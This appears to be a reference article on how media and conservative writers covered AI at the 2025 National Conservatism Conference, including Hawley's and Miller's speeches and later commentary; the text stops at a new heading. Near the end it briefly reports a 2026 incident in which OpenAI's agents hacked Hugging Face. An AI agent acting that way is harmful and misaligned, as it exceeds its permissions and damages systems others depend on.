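# Media coverage of AI at the 2025 National Conservatism Conference

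## The September 2025 conference and what speakers said about AI

The National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, is a gathering of politicians, officials, academics and journalists on the right. Its organizers promote national conservatism, a movement that puts nation, religion and family first and is willing to use state power to support them. The fifth conference, NatCon 5, met at the Westin hotel in Washington on 2–4 September 2025. Several speakers attacked the artificial intelligence industry while President Trump was courting its executives. He hosted some of them for dinner at the White House on the conference's last evening. Reporters and commentators presented this as a populist right growing disillusioned with Big Tech.

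### The conference and its factions

The Edmund Burke Foundation, an American think tank founded by the Israeli-American political theorist Yoram Hazony, runs NatCon. The first American conference took place in 2019. Like much recent coverage, AP's *National conservatism asserts its dominance in Trump’s Washington* describes the meeting as a once-fringe gathering that has become the Republican Party's dominant ideological force.

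The usual evidence for this is the guest list. JD Vance gave the keynote in 2021, while running for the Senate, and urged conservatives to attack the universities. AP pointed out that four years later, the administration in which he is vice president was cutting their funding. He spoke again in July 2024, five days before Trump picked him as running mate. *National Conservatism Conference Promises Debate Amid Unity* (Devlin, 2025), a preview for the conservative Daily Signal, named other 2024 speakers who had since taken office, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, border czar Tom Homan and White House deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller. Vance did not speak in 2025, but a record number of speakers came directly from the administration, according to *Beyond Trump*, Lumetta's radio report for the Christian news organization WORLD. They included Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national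 intelligence, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director.

Lumetta reported that more than a thousand people attended. One of them, Brad Littlejohn of the economics think tank American Compass, told her that NatCon does not really develop a policy agenda. He said it shows each year the range of opinion within which the conservative movement can operate. A speech about AI there therefore seems to be decent evidence of what a Republican can now say to other conservatives, but much weaker evidence of what the government will do.

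Most of the coverage focuses on two factions, the populist right and the tech right. The populist right is the part of Trump's coalition that distrusts large companies and elites. The tech right consists of investors and executives who back Trump and want AI built fast with little regulation. The Hill's *What to watch in the National Conservatism Conference that's shaken the right* repeated a Washington Post list of six factions in "Trumpworld". The list gave Vance and Steve Bannon, the former White House strategist, as examples of the populists, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and David Sacks as examples of the tech right. The Post listed the religious right separately from the populists, but the two are hard to distinguish at NatCon because the best-known attacks on the technologists drew on Genesis at least as much as on wages.

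Devlin used other labels, a "Bannon-wing" and a "Thiel-wing", the latter named after the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel was on the 2025 speaker list for a time, but his team told the Daily Signal in early August that he would not be speaking. Elon Musk was never on the list. The tech right was still represented at the conference, though not by the men the press associates with it. The most prominent technologist to attend was Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir. UnHerd (2025) noted that both evangelists for technology and critics of it spoke, and said the New Right needs the enthusiasts' cause if it is to rebuild American industry.

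Critics most often described what they opposed as transhumanism, the view that technology should take people beyond present human limits, including aging and death. Technology had been a subject at NatCon from the start, according to The Daily Signal's *6 Takeaways From the National Conservatism Conference* (2025), but earlier speakers had talked about censorship, economic concentration and the effect on American culture. In 2025, critics also objected to what technology companies were building and to what their founders supposedly believed about human beings.

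### The speeches

Rachel Bovard gave the first full speech, on 2 September. She is a vice president of the Conservative Partnership Institute and sits on the board of the Edmund Burke Foundation, which hosts the conference. She spoke mainly about coalitions. She argued that after the Cold War conservatives had let Wall Street, neoconservatives and corporate libertarians take over a movement that ordinary voters had built, and that new allies could do the same (adapted in The Federalist as *How To Stop MAGA From Getting Corrupted By Its Own Success*, 2025). She said several debates would test the coalition, including those over drones, reproductive technology and commercial surveillance. She called AI the "most pressing" and said it could bring a more efficient and secure future or a "technology-driven totalitarianism".

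She then turned to transhumanism and said, in a line that reporters picked up, "By definition, there is no such thing as a trans-human conservative." She argued on theological grounds that conservatism is about human dignity, which comes from creation in God's image, and that transhumanism makes the serpent's promise in Eden, that people shall be as gods. She called the modern version eugenics backed by venture capital, and predicted that people would use its tools to eliminate children with Down syndrome and to get rid of the burden of caring for the old.

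In The Federalist's text, Bovard did not oppose AI itself, though a reader who knew only her line about transhuman conservatives would think she did. She followed the attack directly with a warning against a "Luddite crouch" and the words "AI research, yes". She endorsed AI in health care, transportation and data analysis, wanted the United States to stay ahead of its adversaries, asked for civil liberties protections, and praised the administration's policy on the technology. She also wanted the engineers to stay in the coalition. *A tale of two ballrooms* (2025), a hostile eyewitness account in the liberal magazine The Argument, reports that she delivered the same passage at the conference, so it was not added for print.

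Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, began the prepared text of his 4 September speech with Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who seeks a plant that restores youth and loses it to a serpent. Hawley said that Silicon Valley's "tech barons" were on the same quest, and that money alone could not explain their fervor for AI. He said they believed it would reinvent human existence, an idea he traced to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957, "I believe in transhumanism". Hawley argued that America rests on the worth and liberty of the common man, that transhumanism rejects his worth, and that AI threatens his liberty. He concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

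In his argument about worth, Hawley says that transhumanism aims to overcome common limits and weaknesses, and that replacing what is common means replacing common people. Farmers, assembly-line workers and builders live by their bodies, he argues, so a world that has left the body behind has no place for them. He also calls transhumanism a project for the few, and his proof is Huxley's phrase that the universe is becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". This evidence is thin, because Hawley grants that Huxley also wrote of "man" in general as the director of evolution, and replies only that Huxley didn't mean it. He also names no living transhumanist, though he attributes the creed to "untold numbers" of the tech class.

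Hawley's argument about liberty does not depend on his claims about transhumanism. He argued that over twenty years each new product had moved power from users to companies: phones that addict children, platforms that record every click, algorithms that sell attention. AI, he said, would entrench the people who had gained that power. It would also take away work, and a man without work cannot support a family or be independent, and so is not free. He cited an unnamed chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within five years, and added his own claim that self-driving vehicles would put the country's 3.5 million truckers out of work almost at once. He linked the two halves of the speech by saying that "AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals whatever its boosters may believe." He therefore did not have to show what anyone in Silicon Valley thinks, because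 the effect on workers would be the same.

Hawley then made four proposals, which go further than the philosophy would lead one to expect:

- A right to a vocation, with most jobs reserved for humans. Only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, give advice on critical medical treatment or act as legal agents.
- Property rights in personal data, liability for companies that use it, and full repeal of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.
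- Guardrails: companies would report each time they replace a worker with a machine, the government would inspect all frontier AI systems, and chatbots would have to meet strict technical standards to protect minors, perhaps with age checks.
- No federal preemption, meaning no use of federal law to block states from making their own AI rules. The Senate had removed a ten-year ban of this kind from a budget bill that summer, and Hawley wanted it to stay dead.

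Early accounts of the speech left out some of this. *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists' Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025), the Daily Signal's news report of the speech as delivered, covers the jobs and data proposals but not the inspection of frontier systems or preemption. The excerpts in *ICYMI* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, also omit both points and emphasize transhumanism, jobs and children. The omitted call for federal inspection of every advanced AI system was about as strong a demand as any elected Republican was making at the time.

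Michael Toscano, director of the Family First Technology Initiative, spoke the same day on a panel called "Tech and the Future of the Family". He criticized the government's case for speeding up AI, which he said rested on the need to beat China and grow the economy, according to Nguyen's *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech*, a report for the technology site The Verge. Toscano summed up the message to families as "To beat China, you must be willing to part ways with everything". Bovard, by contrast, saw staying ahead of foreign rivals as a reason to encourage AI. Toscano also wanted conservatives to draw on labor unions' experience in confronting technological change, and said that if Trump brought the right and the unions together, he might be remembered as "the man who saved the future". *How Trump Can Save the Future*, an essay in Compact, makes the broader claim that rapid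 technological change always provokes a movement to protect workers and families, and that such a movement against AI is natural and inevitable.

The speakers on Toscano's panel held different views. They included Dean Ball, who had recently advised the Trump White House on AI. *Coming in for a Landing* (2025), a speech from the session available from the Foundation for American Innovation, starts from the family and argues the opposing case. The speaker said that no institution depends more than the family on the belief that the future will be better than the present.

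Bannon's remarks on AI are the hardest to weigh. Nguyen quotes him as granting that AI "could have tremendous upsides" and then calling it a bottomless pit, with "a downside that nobody understands and nobody can articulate". He doubted the loyalty of people in Silicon Valley to the United States and did not want them making decisions for Americans. The crowd applauded. He objects less to the technology than to who controls it, and his objection does not depend on theology. Nguyen describes these as "closing remarks" and puts them at the end of an article about AI, which makes them sound like the conference's verdict. But *NatCon Day 3* (DeSanto, 2025), an account in the Michigan Review, a student paper, lists two more speakers after Bannon in the same session and another at dinner. It summarizes his speech as one about foreign policy and the threat from China. The Daily Signal also reported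 a speech on China, in which he called for a "hard decouple" starting the next morning. The remarks on AI were an aside in that speech, or at most one part of it.

### AI among the conference's other stories

Before the conference, political reporters expected technology to be a point of dispute. The Hill named tech and foreign policy as the issues still dividing national conservatives, and highlighted two first-day sessions, "AI and the American soul" and "America and the Israel-Iran War". (At the AI session, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called for something like a holy war on AI developers, and he later confronted Sankar from the floor.) Anna Wellisz, the president of the Edmund Burke Foundation, told The Hill that some conservatives were enthusiastic about AI while others worried about families, children and surveillance. Devlin listed Israel and the Middle East, the Jeffrey Epstein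 revelations, and AI as flashpoints.

Israel got most of the attention once the speeches began. In *Nationalists consolidate US right*, a report for Semafor, Weigel (2025) called it the largest source of disagreement at the conference. Hazony warned from the stage that the quarrel could wreck the coalition. A first-day debate set Max Abrahms, an academic who defended that summer's American strikes on Iran, against Curt Mills, the editor of The American Conservative, who asked why "America First" should make an exception for one country. Weigel's piece mentions Bovard only in a short note near the end, which quotes her on transhumanism and does not mention AI. Lumetta named AI first among the issues on which conservatives were trying to settle a position, but devoted her story to Israel and Iran.

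The Washington Examiner's *National conservatives gather in Washington to consolidate movement* (2025) covered the first day and focused on other subjects: Trump, the state of Britain, immigration, and a speech by Senator Eric Schmitt on what makes someone an American. A few paragraphs describe Bovard's attack on the tech right and quote her phrase "billionaire transhumanist Screwtapes", a reference to C.S. Lewis's demon. But the article never mentions AI, which she had called the most pressing debate. It reports that Hazony was more charitable than Bovard and warned against purging partners.

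Timing accounts for some of this, since the Examiner's reporter and Weigel were writing before Hawley spoke. But Axios' *MAGA dreaming of greater power grabs* (2025) was published five days after the conference closed, and it doesn't mention AI. It is about executive power, from Vought's wish to abolish the Government Accountability Office to calls for sending troops into more cities, and it includes Bannon for his views on redistricting. AP's report doesn't mention AI either. It counts three senators among the speakers and quotes one of them, Schmitt, at length.

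The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, ranked the subject higher than any other outlet did, putting Hawley and the "techno Right" first among its six takeaways, followed by the working class and Israel. Nguyen, who covers technology and politics, wrote that Israel and the threat from technology were the two topics on everyone's minds, and that nearly half of the panels were explicitly about tech. DeSanto lists six panels on the third day, two of them with "tech" in the title. The student reporters from Michigan went to the panels on industrial policy and energy.

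## The Verge's report of a "holy war" on AI developers

Most reporters at NatCon 5 treated AI as one dispute among several, but Nguyen, writing for The Verge, saw it as evidence of a break between the tech right and the populists. She argues that the two groups had "united briefly" to put Trump in the White House, and that the 2025 conference made clear they were no longer aligned. The article was out by 6 September, two days after the conference closed.

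### The exchange between Miller and Sankar

Nguyen opens on the first afternoon, at the end of a culture-war panel called "The Need for Heroism". Shyam Sankar of Palantir had just argued that tech founders were as heroic as the Founding Fathers. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller took the microphone and told him that the AI industry "shares virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". He called its people "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists". They wanted mass unemployment, he said, and planned for a communism based on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He also said they saw humanity as a "bootloader" for superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

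Sankar conceded much of this. He said that Silicon Valley's broadly secular culture had filled a "God-shaped hole" with its belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a capable person can. But he denied that this belief had any implications for the technology itself. He said the genie was out of the bottle, and "that doesn't imply a transhumanist future". He described AI as a powerful tool for enterprising Americans and a way to promote American values.

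Nguyen presents the concession as a clever use of NatCon vocabulary, and points out that the wrong word in that room could have damaged Palantir's relationship with the administration. Nguyen may well be right, but Miller had used the same image in his talk that morning, when he said that AI developers had a god-shaped hole in their souls. The two men seem to have agreed about the culture of Silicon Valley. Sankar was defending AI as a tool while Miller was attacking superintelligence, and in Nguyen's account of the exchange, neither really addressed the other's subject.

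### The panel count and the state of the coalition

Nguyen also claims that nearly half of the conference's panels were explicitly focused on tech and that nearly all the speakers showed deep suspicion of the industry. She gives no count of the tech panels, and other coverage only weakly supports her estimate. The Michigan Review listed six panels for the third day, two of them on tech. Most of the other sessions that reporters named were not about tech. The Argument described one on "The Threat of Islamism in America", and The Hill listed one on overturning the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage decision. The Daily Signal covered a foreign policy session called "The Trump Doctrine" and a panel on the changing media landscape.

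Reporters choose which sessions to mention, so their coverage is a poor sample of the conference. Nguyen's "nearly half" is plausible if she counted every panel at which technology came up, as it did at "The Need for Heroism", but it looks too high if she meant only panels whose announced topic was technology.

The claim about nearly all the speakers is harder to accept. Weigel, who filed on the second day, found a movement elated with Trump on everything but Israel. The critics Nguyen lists had different complaints. Hawley worried about jobs. Mike Benz, whom she groups with him, gave a talk on AI and censorship. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said that censorship by tech companies had set back science. Nguyen acknowledges that the hostility "varied wildly", and that some speakers thought AI could do good if properly harnessed.

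Two of the conference's central figures argued against a break between the factions. According to The Argument, Hazony said that Trump's side had brought in "tech bros", some of whom he did not like at all, but that nobody wins elections without a coalition. Bovard said that "short-term alliances are necessary", though she warned conservatives not to be "doe-eyed" about them. Nguyen quotes Bovard only on transhumanism and omits her wish to keep the engineers.

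Together, the two accounts suggest that the populists distrusted their partner but meant to keep it for as long as it was useful. That fits Nguyen's statement that the factions were no longer on the same page, but not her stronger claim that their coalition had "fractured". "Distrust" is more accurate, and the introduction to her October podcast appearance, The Nation's *The Growing Divide Between MAGA and Big Tech* (2025), uses that word.

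### Dean Ball's explanation

Nguyen's most useful source on the reasons for the hostility is Dean Ball, whom she interviewed the day after the conference. Ball was the primary staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. He therefore had a stake in the policy that some speakers attacked. He also gave a speech at the conference, *Coming in for a Landing*, which he published in his newsletter, *Hyperdimensional*.

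Ball told Nguyen that the animosity came from a feeling that the tech industry was colluding to silence conservatives, a feeling he thought had long been accurate. His examples were algorithms that buried conservative posts, bans from Twitter, lost advertising income, "misinformation" labels and Section 230. All of these concern social media platforms, so on his account, much of the right's anger at AI companies comes from an older grudge against Silicon Valley.

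The grudge is only part of the explanation. Conservatives no longer think the companies are actively censoring them, Nguyen writes, but the industry keeps offending them in other ways, with addictive apps, chatbots marketed to children and genetic modification. Ball's story about Elon Musk supports her. Social conservatives who used a chatbot would have chosen Grok, from Musk's company xAI, because they trusted it. Then Musk added sexualized companion characters, which Ball called "hentai sex bots", and lost their goodwill. Grok's politics had not changed, so their objection was moral.

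Ball also worried about where the argument was heading. He said people could reasonably discuss making chatbots safer for children, but not with those whose real aim was "a sort of religious war against technology and technologists".

### Miller's talk and the words "holy war"

Nguyen's headline resembles Ball's phrase but is based on Miller's talk in the "AI and the American Soul" session. Nguyen writes that Miller called for the populists to wage "a literal holy war" against AI developers. Miller posted his text on 11 September as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025) on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI safety. The text does not contain the words "holy war". Nguyen does not put them in quotation marks, so they are presumably her summary, although Miller could have departed from his text when he spoke.

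In the text, Miller asks for an immediate global halt to the development of superintelligence, backed by strict regulations and treaties. He also wants a campaign to "stigmatize and ostracize" anyone trying to build it. He says people should call superintelligence evil and treat its developers as traitors and as "apostates to our faith". The religious language is therefore Miller's own. But the word "literal" in the headline is wrong, because Miller was asking for ostracism and law, and he later wrote online that he was not calling for violence. The headline also says "populists" made the call, while Nguyen attributes it to one man.

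The talk, "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything", has five parts, covering survival, education, work, marriage and religion. Miller puts the chance that superintelligence would doom humanity at well over 50%. He says many people find this risk too speculative, so he spends most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived.

In his section on work, Miller tailors his argument to his audience. He says that national conservatives believe in borders, yet the administration is letting "alien intelligences" multiply in American data centers, and that these will never assimilate and will take people's jobs. Economists expect growth to create new jobs, but Miller replies that AGI can by definition learn any job a person can, so it would take those too and leave every family on welfare.

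Nguyen also reports that some speakers thought further AI development would lead to "civilizational suicide". She doesn't name them, and more than one person may have used the phrase. In Miller's text, it has a much narrower meaning. Responding to the objection that China will build superintelligence if America does not, he says the two countries are racing off a cliff, not up a mountain. He argues that once both understand this, each will want to stop regardless of what the other does, and neither will be tempted to cheat on a ban, because secretly building a superintelligence would be civilizational suicide.

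The argument works only if both governments believe that nobody could control such a system. A government that thought it could control one would have a strong reason to cheat, and Miller offers little to show that Beijing or Washington would come to agree with him. Still, his claim was about superintelligence. If Nguyen took the phrase from him, she turned it into a claim about AI in general.

Miller does not oppose AI in general. He tells the audience that he is chief science adviser to Keeper, a start-up whose matchmaking app uses "narrow, domain-specific AI" to help people find a spouse. He later wrote that he had no problem with self-driving cars either, whereas Hawley wanted only humans to drive. Nguyen mentions none of this, and she also leaves out the extinction argument and the proposed treaties, the parts of the talk that a specialist in AI safety would recognize. Miller is partly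 to blame for the confusion, because he ends by attacking "the AI industry" as a whole and calling on conservatives to ruin its influence in Washington.

### How typical Miller was

The bigger problem with the article is that Miller was an odd choice to represent the populists. He was attending his first NatCon, and he wrote in the post that he went "in the interests of coalition-building", as part of an effort to raise awareness of AI risks among American conservatives. Commenters discussing Nguyen's article on LessWrong objected that Miller was unrepresentative of Trump's movement because he already belonged to the AI safety community.

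Miller agreed that few people in AI safety support Trump and that few Trump supporters work on AI safety. He blamed people on the left, especially in tech, who assume that Trump's supporters are too stupid to follow the arguments and who shut out anyone who seems to be on the right. He wrote in his post that neglecting these possible allies was a mistake because Republicans controlled the federal government.

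That may be a good reason to go to NatCon, but it doesn't make Miller typical of the attendees. His reception is better evidence about them. He reported good questions from the audience and a lot of interest from conservative media, including an interview for Bannon's program, War Room.

One LessWrong commenter, dr_s, doubted that such allies would last. To dr_s, many of the complaints in Nguyen's article seemed to be that AI systems disagreed with conservatives politically, which a company could fix by building one that agreed with them. dr_s also argued that the movement was loyal to Trump above all, so a large part of it would drop the issue if he came out in favor of AI. Miller replied by asking how many Trump supporters dr_s had talked to about AI safety.

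Nguyen's reporting gives some reason to doubt both predictions. Social conservatives trusted Grok's politics and still turned against it. Trump's earlier backing of AI projects such as Stargate did not win over the critics at NatCon. But a conference speaker's willingness to disagree with Trump is weak evidence of what Trump's voters would do.

The talk also put off some of the people Miller hoped would work with conservatives. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the post, had expected to welcome it but found that it also demonized much of the AI safety community. In the text, Miller lists "Rationalists", the movement that grew up around LessWrong, among the groups that treat superintelligence as a new god. Sotala thought that listeners who believed this would discount the people who had worked hardest on the problem. Miller answered that regulation and treaties would not be enough without moral stigma,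 and that technical safety work often just made AI companies look responsible while they pressed ahead.

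## How conservative and libertarian writers judged the speeches

Writers on the right argued more about Hawley's and Bovard's speeches than about Miller's. Some were glad to see social conservatives take on Silicon Valley. Others thought transhumanism was the wrong target, or that Hawley's remedies would hurt the country he wanted to protect.

### The sympathetic readings

Fred Bauer, a writer from New England, published his response in UnHerd the day after the conference closed. He sorted the two sides into "dynamists", who want to use technology to reshape the material world, and "preservationists", who fear for human dignity. He wrote that both talk about independence, but dynamists mean a country that can compete with Chinese industry and people with more control over nature, while preservationists mean a mind free of digital distraction and a life that Silicon Valley does not run. Bauer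 thought a lasting political order needs both, and he asked national conservatives for an approach to technology that is "genuinely human-centered".

He gave that phrase a specific meaning only when discussing children. He reported that the panel on technology and the family had broadly agreed on age checks for pornography, phone-free schools and limits on minors' access to AI companions. Dozens of states had already passed age-verification laws. None of these measures would help the truckers and young office workers Hawley spoke about. Even Hawley's harshest conservative critic accepted the child protections, so agreement on them is weak evidence of where the right was heading on AI.

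In WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI*, Brad Littlejohn of American Compass called Hawley's account of the ideology behind AI a high point of the conference. He contrasted the speech with the White House dinner that evening, where Mark Zuckerberg sat next to the president. Hawley had recently announced a Senate investigation of Zuckerberg's company, Meta. Littlejohn thought AI had widened the rift between the tech right and social conservatives into a "gaping chasm".

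Littlejohn argued that one can denounce a business model or an ideology without denouncing a technology. Tim Estes, founder of AngelQ AI and a speaker on the family panel, had denounced the business model, and Hawley had denounced the ideology. Littlejohn wrote that calling AI "just a tool" was a tired cliché, but that people could still steer it for now and had to decide through politics where to steer it. The distinction fits Bovard and Estes better than Hawley, whose rule that only humans may drive would ban self-driving trucks whatever their makers believed.

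Littlejohn turned to Toscano for a way to do the steering. Toscano took his idea of a protective movement from Karl Polanyi's 1944 book *The Great Transformation*. He wanted the administration to bring that movement and the economic forces it resists into government, and to set up bodies where they could negotiate. Littlejohn conceded that the dinner's guest list made this look unlikely. Littlejohn later became an adviser to the Alliance for a Better Future, a socially conservative group that works on AI policy, according to *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026). So his article is best read as an early statement by someone who went on to campaign on the issue.

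### Whether transhumanism is the right target

The fullest dissent was *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia*, which The American Conservative published later in September. The article argues that conservatives have long wanted an enemy to replace communism, and that Hawley has chosen one too minor for that role. It describes transhumanism as a fringe notion whose public face is Bryan Johnson, a longevity-obsessed technology entrepreneur with antics that most people laugh at. Trump's movement, it says, arose against open borders, affirmative action and censorship, none of which transhumanists caused. The article also objects to Bovard's description of transhumanism as both boring and an existential threat from hell, since a threat from hell would at least be interesting.

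*MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025), published in Chronicles, another right-wing magazine, makes the opposite case. It argues that the real division in American politics is between humanists and transhumanists, and it counts Vice President Vance among the transhumanists. Its main evidence is a mocking meme that Marc Andreessen posted, and later deleted, after Pope Leo XIV asked people who build AI to cultivate moral discernment. The article also says that Vance and Andreessen hold identical views on AI. That is doubtful, because a City Journal essay from the same autumn quotes Vance saying of the proposed ban on state AI laws that he "could kinda go both ways".

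*Chronicles* reaches its conclusion by defining transhumanists as people who want to speed up AI. Andreessen's meme shows contempt for moral advice, but it doesn't show that he wants to take people beyond human limits. The dissenter had complained about this kind of stretching, which lets the word cover both Johnson's regimen and technological growth in general. Hawley's speech has the same weakness, because it names no living transhumanist. On the narrow question of the label, the dissenter seems to have the stronger argument.

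The dissenter's claim that Trump's movement will not be "swayed by overblown rhetoric" about transhumanism is weaker, and the article cites no polling for it. In Heatmap News polling of registered voters, opposition to a new data center near their homes rose from 42% in August 2025 to 75% a year later, according to INODS UNVEIL's *保守系オピニオン誌が分析した「AIで三つに分裂した右派」*, an article on a Japanese site about emerging risks. The polling covered voters of all parties, and people can object to a nearby building without holding any view about human nature, so the results don't vindicate Hawley's philosophy. But they suggest that hostility to the industry could grow without being based on a theory of transhumanism.

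### What the critics said about jobs and power

An objection to the word "transhumanism" leaves Hawley's claims about jobs and power standing. Several of the dissenters did go further.

On jobs, an article in The American Conservative calls automation "a gift that could free America of its dependence on migrant labor". It argues that robots could pick fruit, AI could write much of the code that foreign programmers on H-1B visas now write, and builders could put up houses with fewer workers. Because Western populations are shrinking, it adds, a country that limits machines will hear more demands for immigrants. This argument is awkward for an audience that wants less immigration to answer, but it works best for jobs that foreigners do. Apart from a remark about a shortage of blue-collar labor, the article doesn't address what Hawley's truckers would do instead.

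The same article warns that China would carry on without guardrails and pull ahead. It also says that unions, which Hawley courts, mostly represent teachers and government workers and support amnesty for illegal immigrants. The warning about China is relevant to rules that would slow the industry down, but the criticism of unions concerns Hawley's allies and has no bearing on whether AI will put people out of work. The article supports stronger data security and some "basic regulations" against machines taking over, but does not discuss the concentration of power.

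Libertarians objected for different reasons. The editors of the magazine *Reason* discussed Hawley's speech on their weekly podcast, and one of them, Gillespie, gave his own view in a post introducing the episode, *Conservatives Are Freaked Out About AI, Self-Driving Cars, Trans People Owning Guns*. He accepted that new technology displaces workers and regarded this as creative destruction, the constant churn on which a free society depends. He was amazed that Hawley wanted companies to list the people who lose jobs to AI, and said the anti-tech right had found an ally in the labor left.

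Gillespie answers Hawley's argument about jobs directly by denying that job losses justify restrictions. This will not persuade anyone who agrees with Hawley that a man without work is not free, and Gillespie does not address corporate power in the post. He and the other dissenting writer both compare Hawley to the unions, but they disagree about immigration. The other writer wants automation so that fewer immigrants will come, while Gillespie celebrates America as a mixture of peoples and attacks Senator Schmitt's speech at the same conference for denying that it is one.

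In *Luddite's lament* (2025), James Pethokoukis, who writes a pro-growth newsletter, accused Hawley of inconsistency. He recalled that Hawley had complained in 2019 that American innovation had shrunk from the Moon landing to smartphones. Since then, Pethokoukis wrote, the industry had restored the country's ability to fly people into space, helped produce a pandemic vaccine, and built AI that may help cure diseases. That is a fair point against Hawley's 2019 complaint. But Pethokoukis also described the 2025 speech as alleging a transhumanist "plot" to displace workers, whereas Hawley had said that AI would serve transhumanist ends even if nobody intended it.

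Of these writers, only Corbin Barthold has a real answer on power, though his essay in *City Journal*, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, does not discuss the conference. He revives the "fusionism" of Frank Meyer, a political theorist who argued in the early 1960s that libertarians and traditionalists needed each other against a common enemy. Barthold applies this argument to the tech right and the populists, with progressives as the enemy. He tells populists that every strong movement needs an elite, and that technologists can supply one to rival the people who run Harvard and the *New York Times*. He tells the tech industry that populists are the Republican base and that it should accept reasonable legal limits.

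Barthold accepts that a few people will hold great power and asks only that they be the right ones. Hawley could hardly accept this, since he complained that the common man loses his liberty to any such elite. Barthold is franker about his reasons in *Tech Progress in Weimar America*, where he explains that he had despaired of progressives on technology and had therefore written about how the industry might keep an uneasy alliance with the right, "if only out of self-preservation".

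### The argument in 2026

Two of the main critical essays of 2026 do not use the word "transhumanism". The first is John Ehrett's *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, in The New Atlantis. It examines an alliance between technologists and families that Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm, proposed in February 2025. Boyle said technology would make it easier to work from home, cut the cost of education and give every child a patient tutor. Ehrett says the alliance was over within a year, with the industry in charge and social conservatives in a subordinate role. As evidence, he cites wider access to abortion pills, the spread of online gambling and repeated attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

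Ehrett believes the collapse was inevitable because the two sides hold rival views of what a person is. He takes from the economist Thomas Sowell the idea of a "constrained vision", in which a human being has a finite body and life and belongs to a particular family and place. He says AI's promoters offer a vision of a person without such limits, who can be a filmmaker one day and a painter the next. His argument is close to Bovard's and Hawley's, but it doesn't depend on anyone in Silicon Valley holding a fringe creed, so the complaint about "paranoia" doesn't apply to it.

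Ehrett also presses the question about jobs harder than most. After a meeting at which a prominent investor predicted a flood of new small businesses, Ehrett chased him down the hallway and asked what kind. The investor paused, then said AI-based replacements for call centers. Ehrett imagines a single mother who loses her call-center job and cannot feed her children on the promise of a basic income in 2040. One unnamed investor is poor evidence about an industry, but the story illustrates a gap in the case for automation, because neither Barthold nor the 2025 dissent had said how such a person would earn a living.

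Calling the alliance's failure "inevitable" is too strong, though. In the same New Atlantis essay, Ehrett writes that American conservatives have often directed technology toward humane ends through laws and norms. If so, the alliance may have failed because the administration chose one partner over the other when it didn't have to.

The second essay, *The Right Needs AI Realism*, appeared in The American Conservative after Trump dropped a planned order on AI testing in May 2026. About eight months earlier, the magazine had run an article mocking the fear of transhumanism. The new essay focuses on a subject that article skipped, which is who governs the machines. The author wants founders and engineers to be heard but not "enthroned", and rejects both panic and unchecked acceleration. The proposals include human officials for decisions about liberty and livelihood, audits wherever AI exercises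 public power, and local consent for data centers, but the essay offers little on lost jobs.

By then, writers were treating the division over AI as established and describing its camps. According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, Greg Conti, an editor-at-large at the magazine, thought the split would shape the American right's future more than anything else. Luke Nicastro, a senior editor at *The American Conservative* who once worked for the Congressional Research Service, identified three camps, while most of the NatCon coverage had described two. Nicastro's skeptics are religious and populist conservatives, including Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. The techno-optimists are the smallest and richest camp. INODS UNVEIL's summary of Nicastro's full article lists Sacks, Andreessen and Dean Ball among them, and gives Ball's employer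 as OpenAI.

Most Republican officeholders, such as Senator Ted Cruz, belong to the third camp. They favor growth and dislike regulation but will accept small concessions, such as making data centers pay for their own power. On this view, two minorities are competing for a majority that has no strong convictions about AI. Nicastro thinks the optimists have the advantage because they have the money, the momentum and the policy machinery, while the skeptics lack a coherent positive vision. He also finds the skeptics' proposals sometimes vague, especially on labor. That is unfair to Hawley, whose list of jobs to reserve for humans was specific enough to alarm both *Reason* and his conservative critics.

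INODS UNVEIL treats Nicastro as a neutral observer, but his colleague Andrew Day soon counted him among those worried about AI. In *The Left Is Right About AI*, Day (2026) says that he and Nicastro, both senior editors, disagree about AI with several regular contributors and with the magazine's executive director, Curt Mills, who had debated Iran at NatCon. Day agrees with the liberal columnist Ezra Klein that AI agents are not acting reliably inside the digital systems everyone depends on. This fear has little to do with human nature or wages. His leading example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Day also saw a consensus forming on the right that such "doomerism" was foolish or worse.

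A week later the same magazine published an example, *For Progressives, Big Tech is Becoming the New Big Oil* (Bokhari, 2026), which compares warnings about AI to the campaign against fossil fuels. Allum Bokhari argues that the oil industry moved toward the Republicans in the 1990s, and that progressives had every reason to vilify it after two former oilmen won the White House in 2000. He sees the same partisan motive now that technology companies have made peace with Trump. According to the article's subtitle, liberal elites "are conspiring to take over the AI safety field".

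Miller says the field already had few Trump supporters, so it is hard to see how it was taken over. Bokhari's history may help explain why Democrats turned on the industry, but it cannot explain why Hawley, DeSantis and Bannon did. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it has a partisan motive.

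## Reports of a split with Trump's technology advisers, and how they held up

While conservative writers argued about Hawley's view of human nature, political reporters asked what his speech meant for Trump. In September 2025, Joe Miller's article for the Financial Times warned that the president's courtship of Big Tech "risks a backlash", and Politico described an already open rift between Trump and leading figures of the America First movement. The anger they described seems to have grown over the next year, but its main targets kept their influence over Trump.

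### The Financial Times and Politico stories

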